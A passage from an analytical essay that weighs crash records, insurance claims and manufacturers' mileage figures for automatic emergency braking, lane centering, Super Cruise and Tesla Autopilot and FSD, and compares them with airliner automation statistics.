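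The companies' influence over what gets published is a bigger concern. To keep results anonymous, PARTS includes a type of vehicle only if at least three companies make it, and it does not publish results by brand. A buyer cannot learn from PARTS whose AEB is worst, and a good average can hide one company's poor system. But PARTS did publish unflattering results for pedestrian AEB and lane departure warning. Its main result also matches that of Cicchino's study of Nissans, which was funded by insurers, who have an interest in accurate results because they pay for the crashes.

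### Do drivers take more risks?

The main objection to machine backups is that they make people careless, an effect researchers call risk compensation. Its strongest form, risk homeostasis theory, holds that people accept a certain level of risk, so if engineers make a car safer, drivers will take more risks until the danger returns to that level.

Researchers in Munich tested this theory on taxi drivers in the early 1980s, when few cars had antilock brakes. The theory predicted that the brakes would not reduce accidents, although they had performed well in tests. *Improved safety through improved technical measures* describes how the researchers randomly assigned drivers to taxis with or without the brakes. Random assignment is rare in this field, and it rules out the possibility that more careful drivers chose the safer cars.

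In the Munich study, vehicles with and without antilock brakes crashed at about the same rate. The researchers identified six ways drivers compensated for the brakes, including paying less attention because they felt safer and overestimating how well the brakes worked in some conditions. But Evans points out that the two groups had different types of crash, and that the crashes the brakes seemed to cause were less severe than those they prevented. This suggests that antilock brakes reduced harm without reducing the number of crashes.

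Later American research found little sign of riskier driving. NHTSA lent people cars fitted with recording equipment for one month with antilock brakes and one month without, and found no significant difference in how they drove. Another NHTSA study measured speeds on public roads and also found no evidence that drivers had adapted to the brakes. A month may be too short for ordinary drivers, who brake less often than taxi drivers, to learn what the brakes can do. But antilock brakes may also have disappointed for reasons other than carelessness. Evans's estimates suggest that drivers with antilock brakes hit the car ahead less often but were hit from behind more often, which could happen even if they drove exactly as before.

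Electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels when a car begins to skid, had a much clearer benefit. Crash studies found that it substantially reduced single-vehicle crashes. The United States has required it on new passenger cars since the 2012 model year.

One likely reason for the difference is that drivers who know their car stops well in the rain can arrive sooner by driving faster or following more closely. Stability control acts when the car is already starting to slide, which most drivers try to avoid, so many may never notice it. If this is right, drivers compensate most for features that they can feel and that let them do something they want to do. AEB falls somewhere between the two. It brakes too late and hard to be a pleasant substitute for ordinary braking, but it could tempt drivers to look at their phones.

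Crash records already include the effects of any such temptation, because they reflect both how many hazards drivers miss and how many of those the automation catches. Suppose AEB catches 60% of the hazards drivers miss. If drivers had stayed as careful as before, rear-end crashes would have fallen by 60%. The actual fall of 49% would then mean that drivers were missing about 28% more hazards but still having about half as many rear-end crashes. The records cannot show whether this happened, because crashes would also have fallen by 49% if drivers had stayed just as careful and AEB had caught 49% of the hazards they missed.

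A drop in rear-end crashes does not by itself show that AEB makes driving safer overall, because a driver who reads messages while relying on it might run off the road or miss a red light. If 30% of a driver's crashes are rear-end crashes and AEB halves those, total crashes fall by 15%. Other crashes would have to rise by about 21% to cancel that gain. The Mazda claims are the best evidence on this because they cover every kind of crash for which the driver was at fault, and they fell even with the simplest set of features.

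## Crash records for adaptive cruise control and lane centering

Nearly every car with adaptive cruise control (ACC) or lane centering also has automatic emergency braking (AEB), so researchers have to compare these cars with cars that have AEB alone.

### Insurance claims for Nissans and BMWs

The first results were encouraging. HLDI's *Impact of Nissan ProPILOT Assist on insurance losses* (2019) covers 2017 and 2018 Nissan Rogues, some of which had ProPILOT Assist, a Level 2 system that adds lane centering to ACC. The table shows the change in claims associated with each feature, adjusted for the other features.

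| Type of claim | AEB | ACC | ProPILOT Assist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage to other people's property | −8.6% | +4.3% | −11.9% |
| Damage to the insured car | −2.0% | +1.9% | −1.1% |
| Injuries to other people | −5.6% | +8.2% | −43.0% |
| Injuries in the insured car, at-fault states | +9.9% | −15.0% | −30.2% |
| Injuries in the insured car, no-fault states | +1.0% | +7.8% | −27.8% |

HLDI concluded that early evidence showed ProPILOT "is preventing crashes and reducing insurance losses", but it was less sure how. Lane departure systems had not consistently reduced claims in its earlier studies, so it suspected that lane centering might simply encourage drivers to use ACC more.

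The evidence was weak. Cars with ProPILOT made up 2% of the insured time, about 9,000 vehicle years out of 462,000. Of the five reductions in the last column, only the 27.8% reduction was statistically significant, and five independent tests of a feature with no effect would produce at least one significant result about 23% of the time. All five figures fell, which is harder to attribute to chance, but they are not independent because a single crash can lead to several kinds of claim.

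A Rogue with ProPILOT also has ACC, so comparing it with a Rogue that has only AEB means multiplying the estimates in the two columns. For damage to other people's property, 1.043 times 0.881 is 0.92, a fall of 8% rather than the 12% given by 0.881 alone.

Two years later, HLDI repeated the study with 2019 models included. According to Cicchino, AEB was still associated with 8% fewer property damage claims, but neither ACC nor ProPILOT was associated with a further reduction.

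In 2017, HLDI found that Tesla Model S claims for damage to the insured car were 13% lower after Autopilot became available than in an earlier period when the cars had other assistance features. But Tesla had also added side-collision avoidance and other features, and HLDI could not tell which software each car was running. Claims for damage to other people's property, which should fall if there are fewer rear-end crashes, did not change significantly.

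The BMW results looked better for adaptive cruise control. HLDI's *2013–17 BMW collision avoidance features* (2021) compares cars that had each package with cars that had none of these features, using data from about 8 million insured vehicle years.

| Package | Damage to other people's property | 95% interval | Damage to the insured car |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEB | −12.8% | −15.8% to −9.6% | −7.0% |
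| AEB and ACC | −24.7% | −34.8% to −13.0% | −6.7% |
| AEB, ACC and lane centering | −25.0% | −28.8% to −21.0% | −8.6% |

Adding ACC seems to double the benefit, but Cicchino found that BMWs with ACC also had a better version of AEB. On some models, AEB worked only up to 35 mph in cars without ACC but at all speeds in cars with it. The extra reduction could come entirely from the better AEB, so we can't tell from these claims what ACC contributed.

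That problem does not affect the comparison between the last two packages, since both had the better AEB. Lane centering appears to have added almost nothing. In Insurance-Canada.ca (2020), Matt Moore of HLDI suggested that this was because BMW intended the system only for freeways, which are relatively safe, and because it works only when the driver switches it on. HLDI did not publish an interval for the comparison, but treating the two estimates as independent gives a wide range, from about 15% fewer claims to 16% more.

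### Police reports from 17 states

Insurance claims include car park bumps and other crashes that a motorway system cannot prevent. To see whether these crashes had hidden a benefit, Cicchino examined police reports from 2013 to 2022 on the same Nissans and BMWs. She counted only crashes in which the car ran into the vehicle ahead, left the road or sideswiped a vehicle going the same way. She excluded lane departure crashes in which the driver was deliberately changing lanes. She then looked separately at motorways and at roads with speed limits of 35 mph or less.

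The table gives rate ratios between Rogues that had ProPILOT and Rogues that had only the relevant emergency feature, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Type of crash | Compared with | Motorways | Slow roads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | AEB alone | 0.74 (0.55 to 1.00) | 0.57 (0.41 to 0.80) |
| Lane departure | Lane keeping assistance alone | 0.75 (0.56 to 1.00) | 0.69 (0.51 to 0.93) |

Cicchino found that both kinds of crash were about a quarter less common on motorways for cars with ProPILOT. But ProPILOT may not explain this difference, because the reductions were at least as large on slow roads, where drivers seldom use such systems. Below 37 mph, ProPILOT's lane centering works only when the car is following another vehicle.

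Some drivers use ACC on slow roads, so the check is not perfect. But the earlier formula for equipped cars, 1 − *u* + *u* × *r*, gives the use needed to explain the result. Even if ProPILOT prevented every rear-end crash while it was on (*r* = 0), driving with it on would have to account for 43% of the expected crashes on slow roads to produce a ratio of 0.57, which is very unlikely. The motorway ratio of 0.74 would require 26%, but in studies of other makes, drivers had Level 2 systems on for only 8% to 20% of their motorway miles on average.

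Much of the difference must therefore come from something else about these cars or their owners. Headlights are one possible cause. The reduction in lane departure crashes on motorways was greatest in the dark (ratio 0.57), and IIHS reports that Rogues with ProPILOT were more likely to have headlights rated acceptable instead of poor. In other IIHS research, acceptable headlights cut single-vehicle crashes at night by about 15%, so headlights probably explain only part of the gap. The owners may also drive differently.

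It is tempting to use the slow roads to correct the motorway result. If better headlights and more careful owners lowered the rear-end rate by the same proportion everywhere, the effect of ProPILOT on motorways would be

0.74 ÷ 0.57 = 1.30

Taken literally, this means that ProPILOT increased rear-end crashes on motorways by 30%, but chance could easily explain the increase. There were only 73 rear-end crashes involving ProPILOT cars on motorways and 54 on slow roads, so a rough 95% interval runs from a 17% decrease to a 100% increase.

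The correction also assumes that both groups of owners did the same share of their driving on motorways. Cicchino had odometer readings but no record of which roads the cars used. If ProPILOT owners drove 35% of their miles on motorways and other owners drove 30%, and the groups were otherwise the same, the ratios would be 1.17 on motorways and 0.93 elsewhere. Dividing the first by the second would give an apparent 26% increase in crashes even if ProPILOT had no effect. This error is plausible because people who drive a lot on motorways have more reason to buy a motorway system. The slow-road check therefore undermines the claim that ProPILOT prevents crashes without showing that it causes them.

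For the BMWs, Cicchino excluded rear-end crashes because the cars differed in AEB. On motorways, cars with lane centering had a lane departure rate 0.89 times that of cars with lane keeping assistance alone, with an interval from 0.68 to 1.17. The difference was not significant on motorways or on slow roads. The BMW result is easier to interpret than the Nissan one because it shows no apparent benefit that needs explaining, but it is based on only 72 crashes among cars with lane centering.

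### Crashes involving Super Cruise

Neither HLDI nor Cicchino knew whether a system was on when a car crashed. General Motors can often find out, because its cars send records of when Super Cruise switches on and off. *Analysis of Field Effects Associated with the GM Super Cruise System* (Leslie, Kiefer and colleagues, 2022) used these records to study Cadillacs in 12 states. General Motors paid for the study and again employed three of the five authors.

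The researchers began with 2,351 crashes, of which 276 were of a suitable type and happened on roads where Super Cruise could operate. Only 18 of those involved cars with Super Cruise, and 11 of the 18 were the kinds of crash it might affect. In eight cases, General Motors could establish whether the system was on. It had been on at about the time of one crash, but the researchers could not tell whether it played any part.

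Drivers used Super Cruise for about 18% of their motorway distance, so if it had no effect on safety, one or two of the eight crashes would be expected to happen with it on, and one did. But eight crashes were too few to show a benefit, because even if the system had no effect, there was about a 20% chance that none of them would happen with it on. At least four would have had to happen with it on to suggest harm, and that would be a typical result only if Super Cruise made crashes about four and a half times as likely.

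The researchers also compared cars with and without Super Cruise, all of which had AEB, lane keeping assistance and other emergency features. Using crashes in which the car was struck to estimate exposure, they found that cars with Super Cruise had about 1.6 to 1.9 times the odds of a sideswipe on roads where the system worked. The increase was not statistically significant, and these cars also had more sideswipes on other roads. When the researchers used sideswipes on those other roads as the control, the odds ratio fell to 1.07. The same kind of check had removed an apparent benefit for Nissan. The odds of a rear-end crash were about 40% lower with Super Cruise, but the confidence intervals ranged from about a tenth to three times the odds without it.

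Leslie and colleagues calculated how many crashes researchers would need to detect an effect of Super Cruise. If the system prevents 20% of relevant crashes while it is on, and drivers use it for 20% of their distance, crashes among equipped cars would fall by only 4%. With a quarter of the cars equipped, researchers would need 14,542 relevant crashes for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. The largest such comparison in the study had 73.

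### Braking, lane changes and reminders

Because there were so few crashes to count, many of the same researchers used surrogate measures. In *Field Study of the Level 2 Super Cruise Using Telematics Data*, LeBlanc, Leslie and colleagues collected data over the air from 2,642 Cadillacs for 14 months, including 1.7 million miles with Super Cruise on. They compared drives along the same stretches of road at similar times of day. The odds of braking harder than 2.6 m/s² were 42% lower with Super Cruise on than in a mixture of manual driving and ACC.

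In *Results from a Large-Scale Telematic Field Study of a Level 2 System*, LeBlanc, Leslie and colleagues repeated the work with 5,829 newer cars and 2.8 million miles on Super Cruise. Hard braking was 37% less frequent with the system on in the light traffic where drivers mostly used it, and 22% less frequent in heavier traffic. Drivers also changed lanes 54% to 75% less often per mile.

These comparisons are better than most because they match the road and the time of day. But braking at 2.6 m/s² is not an emergency, so the measure shows smoother driving rather than fewer emergencies. A car slowing at that rate from 110 km/h would take almost 12 seconds and 180 metres to stop.

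Much of the smoothness probably comes from ACC. In the first study, the odds of hard braking were 40% lower in sedans using ACC alone than in manual driving, about the same reduction as with Super Cruise. ACC also reduced harsh braking and very short gaps in the earlier field tests.

Fewer lane changes could prevent crashes, a benefit Cicchino's study would have missed because she excluded drivers who were changing lanes from her count of lane departure crashes. But the drop in lane changes may partly reflect when people use the system, since a driver who wants to weave through traffic is likely to steer by hand.

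LeBlanc and colleagues also looked at the five seconds after Super Cruise switched off. When the system had asked the driver to take over and there was no exit nearby, hard braking was about twice as likely as on matched drives, even after they allowed for the slowing that usually accompanies a switch to manual control. They could not tell whether the driver or the car had braked. In some cases, the driver may have noticed slow traffic late, or the system may have reached its limits at a difficult moment. Smooth driving while the system is on may therefore be followed by some rougher handovers.

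Super Cruise issued at least one attention reminder in 47% of the periods it was on in the first study and 49% in the second, or at least one every 12 to 14 miles. Half of those periods in the first study, however, lasted less than 2.6 minutes. Some reminders occurred because the camera had lost track of the driver's eyes. Drivers resolved about 90% of reminders before the car escalated its alerts. Even so, 32% of the cars whose drivers used Super Cruise in the first study locked them out of the system at least once.

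No car in either study sent an automatic crash notification, the alert that follows a serious collision, while Super Cruise was on. With no notifications in 4.5 million miles, the 3/*n* rule gives an upper limit of one such crash per 1.5 million miles. We can learn little about the system from this, because in the first study the same cars also sent no notifications over roughly another 8 million motorway miles with Super Cruise off.

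### How many crashes could these systems prevent?

Even a perfect motorway system could prevent only a small share of all crashes. Cicchino cites an IIHS estimate that 6% of police-reported crashes in the United States in 2021 were rear-end crashes or unintentional lane departures on interstate highways. If every car had partial automation and drivers used it for half their miles on those roads, the most it could prevent would be

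6% × 0.5 = 3%

of all crashes. AEB and lane keeping assistance would prevent some of these anyway. If they prevented 30% of them, 2.1% would be left, and a system that stopped half of those would reduce total crashes by about 1%. If drivers used the system for only 18% of their miles, as the Cadillac owners did, the maximum would be 1.1% before subtracting anything for AEB.

The ceiling depends on where the systems work. Super Cruise now operates on some undivided roads, and Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) operates on city streets, where many more crashes happen. The figure also counts crashes rather than deaths, and motorway crashes happen at high speed. Still, the ceiling explains why HLDI's claims data were unlikely to reveal a benefit, since a system could work very well and still change an insurer's total by less than the margin of error.

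The possible harm is not limited in the same way, since a bad system could cause crashes that would not otherwise have happened. But low use also makes harm hard to detect. If a system doubled the rate of relevant crashes while it was on, and drivers used it for 18% of their interstate miles, total crashes would rise by only about 1.1%.

### No evidence of benefit, or evidence of harm?

No one has yet found a safety benefit from partial automation in crash records, so IIHS president David Harkey's description of it as "a convenience feature like power windows or heated seats" is fair in that respect. Unlike those features, however, partial automation requires the driver's supervision, and the same records leave open whether it does harm.

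Cicchino concluded that there was no convincing evidence that the Nissan and BMW systems brought an additional safety benefit. This is more accurate than IIHS's announcement that her study confirmed they brought none. The interval for BMW was 0.68 to 1.17. If 18% of the relevant crashes would have happened during driving with lane centering on, a system that prevented all of them would give a ratio of 0.82, well inside the interval. A system that nearly doubled the crash rate while it was on would give 1.17, at the upper edge, so the results are compatible with either.

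The result is some evidence against very large increases in crashes. On the same assumptions, a system that tripled the crash rate would give a ratio of 1.36, which is outside the interval. The strong version of the general view predicts that crashes will rise because drivers stop watching. If that happened with these BMWs, the rise was probably less than threefold. These early systems also required hands on the wheel, so the result may not apply to hands-free ones.

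The crash records don't support the optimistic view either. The apparent benefit for Nissan also appeared on roads where drivers rarely used the system, and PARTS, which covered far more crashes, found that adding lane centering to lane keeping assistance made no clear difference. The systems do produce smoother braking and longer following gaps, but nobody has yet shown that these lead to fewer crashes.

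### Knowing whether the system was on

Researchers can't tell whether partial automation reduces crashes without knowing both how many crashes happen with the system on and how many miles are driven with it on. Recent studies often have only the crash counts. *Data-Driven Analysis of Crash Patterns in SAE Level 2 and Level 4* (2025), for example, searches reported crashes for features that tend to occur together. One of its strongest patterns is that 96% of crashes identified through the cars' own data transmissions were Tesla crashes with no serious injury alleged. This pattern reflects how Tesla learns about crashes and doesn't measure how often its cars crash.

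Researchers can calculate a crash rate for driverless cars only if they know the cars' mileage. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reports that Waymo's cars, which had covered about 50 million driverless miles, had a crash rate 68% below that of human drivers. The researchers could not calculate rates for other companies because their mileage was unavailable.

Crash counts for partial automation are unreliable. NTSB (2026) criticised the lack of any federal requirement for cars to record data on partial automation, and found that manufacturers were not sufficiently aware of crashes that happened while it was on. Meanwhile, use is growing, and Ford reported that drivers covered 88% more miles with BlueCruise in 2025, according to Autoblog's *Hands-Free Driving Is Surging*.

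General Motors may be closest to an answer. Its latest crash study with UMTRI, described in CollisionWeek's *GM-UMTRI Study Finds Advanced Driver Assistance Features Cut Injury Crashes* (2026), used about 300 times as many crashes as the Super Cruise study started with. If General Motors matched those crashes to its records of when Super Cruise was on, researchers could compare driving with the system on and off, rather than cars with and without it. Comparing cars dilutes the system's effect because drivers use it only some of the time. Leslie and colleagues calculated that when half the cars have a system that prevents 20% of relevant crashes, detecting the effect takes 4,951 crashes if drivers use it for a fifth of their distance, but only 201 if they use it all the time. Researchers comparing driving with the system on and off would still have to match the roads and traffic.

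## What manufacturers' mileage figures can and cannot show

Tesla, like General Motors, can tell when its systems are on, and it publishes the best-known comparisons of driving with them on and off. The table shows the average distance between crashes.

| System | Reported for | System on | System off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot | Third quarter of 2025 | 6.36 million miles | 993,000 miles |
| Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD | February 2026 | 5.3 million miles | 2.2 million miles |

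The Autopilot figures come from Collision Repair Mag's *Self Assessment* and the FSD figures from Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven*. Tesla counted 830 "major collisions" in about 4.4 billion miles with FSD on in the United States and Canada. It compared them with manual driving in Teslas with automatic emergency braking (AEB) and other active safety features, and with an estimated US average of one major collision every 660,000 miles. The second comparison makes FSD look eight times as safe as ordinary driving. Electrek found the same figures on Tesla's page when owners' total passed 10 billion miles. By late 2026 Tesla was claiming a ninefold advantage, according to Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, a newsletter critical of the company.

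The older and simpler Autopilot looks safer than FSD in the table, probably because people use it mainly on motorways, where crashes are rarer. InsideEVs' *Tesla Says Autopilot Is Getting Better. But It's Crashing More* reports that Autopilot's crash rate rose for a third straight quarter in 2025. Without the miles driven on each type of road, nobody outside Tesla can tell whether the system, the roads or the drivers changed.

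### What Tesla counts

In its evidence for European regulators, Tesla defines a major collision as one that sets off an airbag or another single-use restraint. A minor collision changes the car's speed by at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds without setting off any of these. Tesla attributes a crash to FSD if the system was on at any point in the five seconds before it.

NHTSA requires companies to report crashes up to 30 seconds after a system switches off, but if a driver takes over from FSD ten seconds before hitting something, Tesla counts the crash as manual. From January to October 2025, Tesla recorded 142 major collisions in 1.21 billion motorway miles with FSD on, and 2,430 in 11.4 billion miles of manual driving. Moving 104 crashes from the manual group to the FSD group would make the two rates equal. That is only 4% of the manual crashes but nearly three quarters of the number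 Tesla attributed to FSD, so late takeovers probably explain some but not all of the difference.

The US average is a much worse comparison. Tesla based it on a government sample of crashes in which at least one vehicle needed towing, and many of those are too mild to set off an airbag. For Reuters (2026), Marco Benedetti, a University of Michigan researcher who used to work at NHTSA, recalculated an earlier Tesla claim using only airbag crashes for both Tesla and the US average, and an apparent tenfold advantage fell to about threefold. Benedetti did not think this showed that FSD was three times as safe, because other problems remained. For example, the average Tesla is 4.1 years old, while the average American vehicle is 12.8.

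By Tesla's own figures, FSD could account for only part of the eightfold advantage. Manually driven Teslas already go 3.3 times as far between major collisions as Tesla's figure for the US average, and Teslas with FSD on go only 2.4 times as far as those driven manually.

General Motors claims that Super Cruise has had no at-fault crashes in 700 million hands-free miles. Koopman, in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, points out that this does not mean it has had no crashes. At the rate for manually driven Teslas on motorways, 700 million miles would include about 149 major collisions. Super Cruise might well have far fewer, but a count of only at-fault crashes cannot show that, especially when the driver is responsible for supervising the car.

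### Simpson's paradox

Differences between roads can do more than exaggerate a benefit. They can make a harmful system look helpful, as in this invented example:

| Road | System on | Manual |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 45 crashes in 90 million miles (0.50 per million) | 12 crashes in 30 million miles (0.40 per million) |
| Town | 22 crashes in 10 million miles (2.20 per million) | 140 crashes in 70 million miles (2.00 per million) |
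| Both | 67 crashes in 100 million miles (0.67 per million) | 152 crashes in 100 million miles (1.52 per million) |

The system raises the crash rate by 25% on motorways and 10% in town, yet the overall rate is 56% lower with it on. Drivers used it for 90 million miles on motorways, which are safer, and only 10 million in town. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. Analysts can correct for it by comparing crash rates on the same type of road, or by recalculating both overall rates as if driving with the system on and off had involved the same mix of roads.

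### Goodall's adjustment

In *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*, Goodall (2023) applied this correction to Tesla's quarterly Autopilot reports from July 2018 to March 2021. On average, the crash rate with Autopilot on was 43% lower than in manual driving with active safety features.

Tesla did not publish miles by road type, so Goodall took them from the MIT study of Tesla drivers, in which 93% of Autopilot miles and 30% of manual miles were on roads with speed limits of at least 55 mph. He treated these roads as motorways. To compare crash rates, he used a national naturalistic driving study of about 3,500 people, in which crashes were 2.01 times as frequent per mile on other roads as on motorways.

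If crashes are *k* times as frequent off the motorway, the adjusted ratio is

0.566 × (0.30 + 0.70*k*) ÷ (0.93 + 0.07*k*)

With *k* at 2.01, this gives 0.90. Autopilot's advantage shrinks from 43% to 10%, and in two of the eleven quarters it disappears.

Goodall then adjusted for age. Tesla owners were concentrated between 50 and 70, and few were under 40. If their ages were distributed like those of all American drivers, the reported crash rates would be about 11% higher. This adjustment affects comparisons between Teslas and the national average, but not the 10% difference between Autopilot and manual driving, because Goodall assumed that the same owners did both.

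The remaining 10% depends heavily on *k*, so it does not measure Autopilot's benefit. Goodall's *k* of 2.01 covers severe and police-reportable crashes, while Tesla counted crashes that set off a restraint. For airbag crashes alone, the national study gives a *k* of about 0.9, based on only about nine crashes. With that value, Autopilot would keep a 47% advantage. In Tesla's 2025 data, manually driven cars had major collisions about 3.5 times as often off motorways as on them. With a *k* of 3.5, Autopilot's crash rate would be 32% higher than that of manual driving. The two rates are equal when *k* is about 2.3, so a modest increase in Goodall's value would be enough to make Autopilot look more dangerous than manual driving.

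### Tesla's figures by road type

Tesla has since published the data Goodall lacked. The table shows its North American figures for major collisions per million miles from January to October 2025. The manual column covers cars with active safety features.

| Road | FSD on | Manual | Difference | Share of FSD miles | Share of manual miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 0.118 | 0.213 | −45% | 63% | 46% |
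| Main road | 0.144 | 0.459 | −69% | 11% | 10% |
| Urban through road | 0.383 | 0.760 | −50% | 22% | 33% |
| Local street | 0.597 | 0.999 | −40% | 4% | 11% |

Overall, the rate was 61% lower with FSD on. It would have been 48% lower if the FSD miles had been split among the four road types as the manual miles were. Simpson's paradox across these four road types therefore explains part of the apparent benefit, but not most of it.

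Besides time of day, Tesla did not control for traffic, weather or how complicated the driving was, all of which could matter a great deal. Suppose FSD has no effect on safety, and that some motorway driving, such as in heavy rain, is four times as dangerous as the rest. If half of manual miles but only an eighth of FSD miles were in such conditions, FSD would appear to cut crashes by 45%, the same as the difference in the table. The gap in conditions would not need to be that large if other factors also contributed. Koopman notes that FSD can switch off in sun glare, which is also hard for people, and that owners who pay for FSD may be safer drivers.

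The cars may differ too. The FSD figures cover only cars with Tesla's newer Hardware 4 computer, while the manual group seems to also include older cars. Cicchino's slow-road check can't be used here because FSD works on almost every kind of road.

Koopman concluded that FSD might be either safer or more dangerous in comparable conditions, and that Tesla's report supports no useful conclusion. That is slightly too strong for the figures by road type, because the biases could hide a real increase in crashes only if they lowered the apparent rate by more than 45% on motorways and 69% on main roads. These figures are better evidence for the optimistic view than the eightfold claim is, but they are still weak evidence of cause and effect.

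Koopman also cites insurance data in which Tesla's losses are unremarkable. Those losses are a poor test of FSD because it accounted for only about 7% of the miles in Tesla's data. Even if FSD halved crashes while it was on, the fleet's crashes would fall by less than 4%.

The same data offer some support for using machines as a backup to human drivers. Among manually driven Teslas on motorways, those with active safety features had 67% fewer major collisions per mile than those without. But the cars without these features are mostly early models, so age and other improvements probably account for some of the difference.

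Outside analysts have crash reports but not the mileage that goes with them. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla's record month*, counted 236 crashes involving Tesla's driver assistance in July 2026, four of them fatal. Motorhead found 950 crashes with airbag deployments in NHTSA's records for January to September 2026, about 2.7 times as many as a year earlier, and argued that crashes had risen faster than miles. Part of any rise in crashes per mile could come from a change in where people drive. Between Tesla's reports of November 2025 and October 2026, the share of FSD miles driven off motorways grew from 36% to 42%. If the crash rate on each type of road stayed at its 2025 level, that change would raise the overall rate by about 7%.

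### The "40% fewer crashes" claim

A manufacturer's mileage figures can also mislead a government agency. In January 2017, NHTSA closed its investigation of the crash that killed Joshua Brown. The agency reported that Tesla's crash rate had fallen by almost 40% after the company installed Autosteer, the lane-centering part of Autopilot. Using Tesla's data, NHTSA had found 1.3 airbag deployments per million miles before installation and 0.8 after. The second figure included all driving after installation, whether or not Autosteer was on.

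Quality Control Systems, a research firm, sued to obtain the data and published its analysis in 2019 as *NHTSA's Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla's Autosteer Driver Assistance System*. The data covered 43,781 cars, but most were missing some of the mileage from around the time of installation. The firm concluded that the 40% fall came from the way NHTSA handled these gaps.

Suppose, for example, that 100 cars each travel 10,000 miles before installation and 10,000 after, and that the group has one crash in each period. The crash rate is one per million miles in both periods. If the earlier mileage is missing for 40 cars and an analyst counts it as zero, the rate before installation becomes one crash in 600,000 miles, and the rate appears to fall by 40%.

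Only 5,714 cars, 13% of the total, had complete mileage for both periods. Their crash rate rose by 59%, from 0.76 to 1.21 per million miles. This does not show that Autosteer caused crashes, since these cars might have been unusual and the firm itself doubted the quality of the data. Tesla objected that the analysis had left out most of the cars.

NHTSA had said in 2018 that it had not assessed how effective Autosteer was. After the firm published its findings, the agency said it would review them. By then, Tesla had been citing the 40% figure for two years as evidence that Autopilot was safe.

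### Comparing manual, supervised and driverless cars

Testing Norman's claim that danger peaks just below full automation requires comparing all three kinds of driving. Waymo has the most evidence on driverless cars. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026) reports Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. In that analysis, Waymo's cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

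The 85% reduction that Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, has claimed for FSD is close to Waymo's figure, but the two percentages measure different things. Tesla compared crashes in which its cars' airbags deployed with crashes nationwide in which vehicles of any age were towed. According to Reuters, Waymo compares crashes of the same severity in the cities where it operates, and adjusts for the types of road and neighbourhood. In Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues (2025), Waymo's researchers used police reports from four states to calculate separate human crash rates for freeways and surface streets. Even with this better method, Waymo compares its cars with human drivers in general, including drunk drivers and people in old cars without AEB. A fair comparison with FSD would need supervised cars on the same streets.

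Motorhead counted 24 crashes by Tesla's robotaxis, which use a modified version of FSD, in nearly 2 million driverless miles through September 2026. That is about one every 80,000 miles, but most of these crashes caused no injuries, and they happened in city traffic. Comparing that rate with one major collision every 5.3 million miles would make driverless operation look more than 60 times as dangerous, largely because the two figures count different kinds of crashes.

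A good three-way comparison would use similar cars with the same emergency features, driven on the same roads in the same conditions, and would count the same kinds of crash. It would attribute each crash to whichever arrangement was in use when the hazard appeared, even if the driver took over before the impact. It would also have to keep drivers from choosing when to use the system, as the Utah researchers did on a small scale by assigning manual days at random.

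A manufacturer could do the same by making the system unavailable on random days and comparing the crash rate for all driving on those days with the rate on other days. At Tesla's manual crash rate on motorways, detecting a 20% reduction in crashes would take about 1.7 billion motorway miles in each group, and more if drivers used the system for only part of the distance. Few companies have enough cars to do that, but Tesla's North American customers drove 11.4 billion motorway miles manually in ten months.

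## Has automation made airliners safer?

Airliners are the usual example of partial automation that works. Pilots spend much of each flight supervising an autopilot, and fatal accidents are extremely rare. Airlines know how many flights they make, so exposure is easier to measure than for cars. It is hard to tell how much of this safety is due to the automation.

### Four generations of jets

Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents 1958–2025* (2026) sorts airliners into four generations by cockpit technology. The table gives the latest ten-year average for each. The averages for the first two generations end in the early 1980s and the late 2000s, when few of those aircraft were still flying.

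| Generation | In service from | What it added | Fatal accidents per million flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1952 | Dials and gauges, early autopilots | 2.45 |
| Second | 1964 | Better autopilots and automatic throttles | 1.11 |
| Third | 1980 | Screens, computers that follow a programmed route, terrain warnings | 0.14 |
| Fourth | 1988 | Electronic flight controls that keep the aircraft within safe limits (flight envelope protection) | 0.04 |

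At the latest rates, the third generation has one fatal accident in about 7 million flights and the fourth has one in 25 million. Two kinds of accident fell especially sharply. Controlled flight into terrain, in which the crew flies a working aircraft into the ground or water, was 87% rarer in the third generation than in the second. Fatal losses of control in flight were 91% rarer in the fourth generation than in the third. Airbus credits navigation technology and terrain warnings for the first improvement and envelope protection for the second, but also credits regulation, training and safety culture.

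Airbus has an interest in this conclusion, since its own aircraft made 79% of fourth-generation flights in 2025. It classifies Boeing's 737 MAX as third-generation, so the two MAX crashes count against the older technology. Airbus also leaves out the crash of a fourth-generation Boeing 787 that killed 260 people in June 2025, because investigators had not yet established the cause. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) omits the crash for the same reason.

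These choices matter because fatal accidents were few. Each generation made roughly 150 million flights over the decade, so the rates correspond to about 21 fatal accidents for the third generation and 6 for the fourth. Moving the MAX crashes to the fourth generation and adding the 787 would change the counts to 19 and 9. The newer jets would still look about twice as safe, but the gap could much more plausibly be due to chance.

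### The aircraft or the era?

The falls of 87% and 91% are based on averages over each generation's whole life, so they compare different decades. Second-generation jets did much of their flying when engines failed more often and pilots trained on cruder simulators. The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group, made up of regulators, companies and researchers, listed these changes in its *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013) for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Its list also included better procedures, training in teamwork and the sharing of safety data, but it did not estimate how much each change contributed.

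In 1998, one of the group's sponsors, the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, set a goal of cutting the fatality rate of American airlines 80% by 2007. It reported a fall of 83%. Jets often fly for more than 20 years, so new aircraft could explain only part of such a fast improvement.

Boeing's figures for individual models help to separate the aircraft's effect on safety from that of the era in which it flew. The table gives the rate of accidents that both killed someone and destroyed the aircraft, over each model's whole history.

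| Aircraft | Airbus's generation | Fatal hull losses per million departures |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing 737-300 to -500 | Third | 0.27 |
| Boeing 737-600 to -900 | Third | 0.08 |
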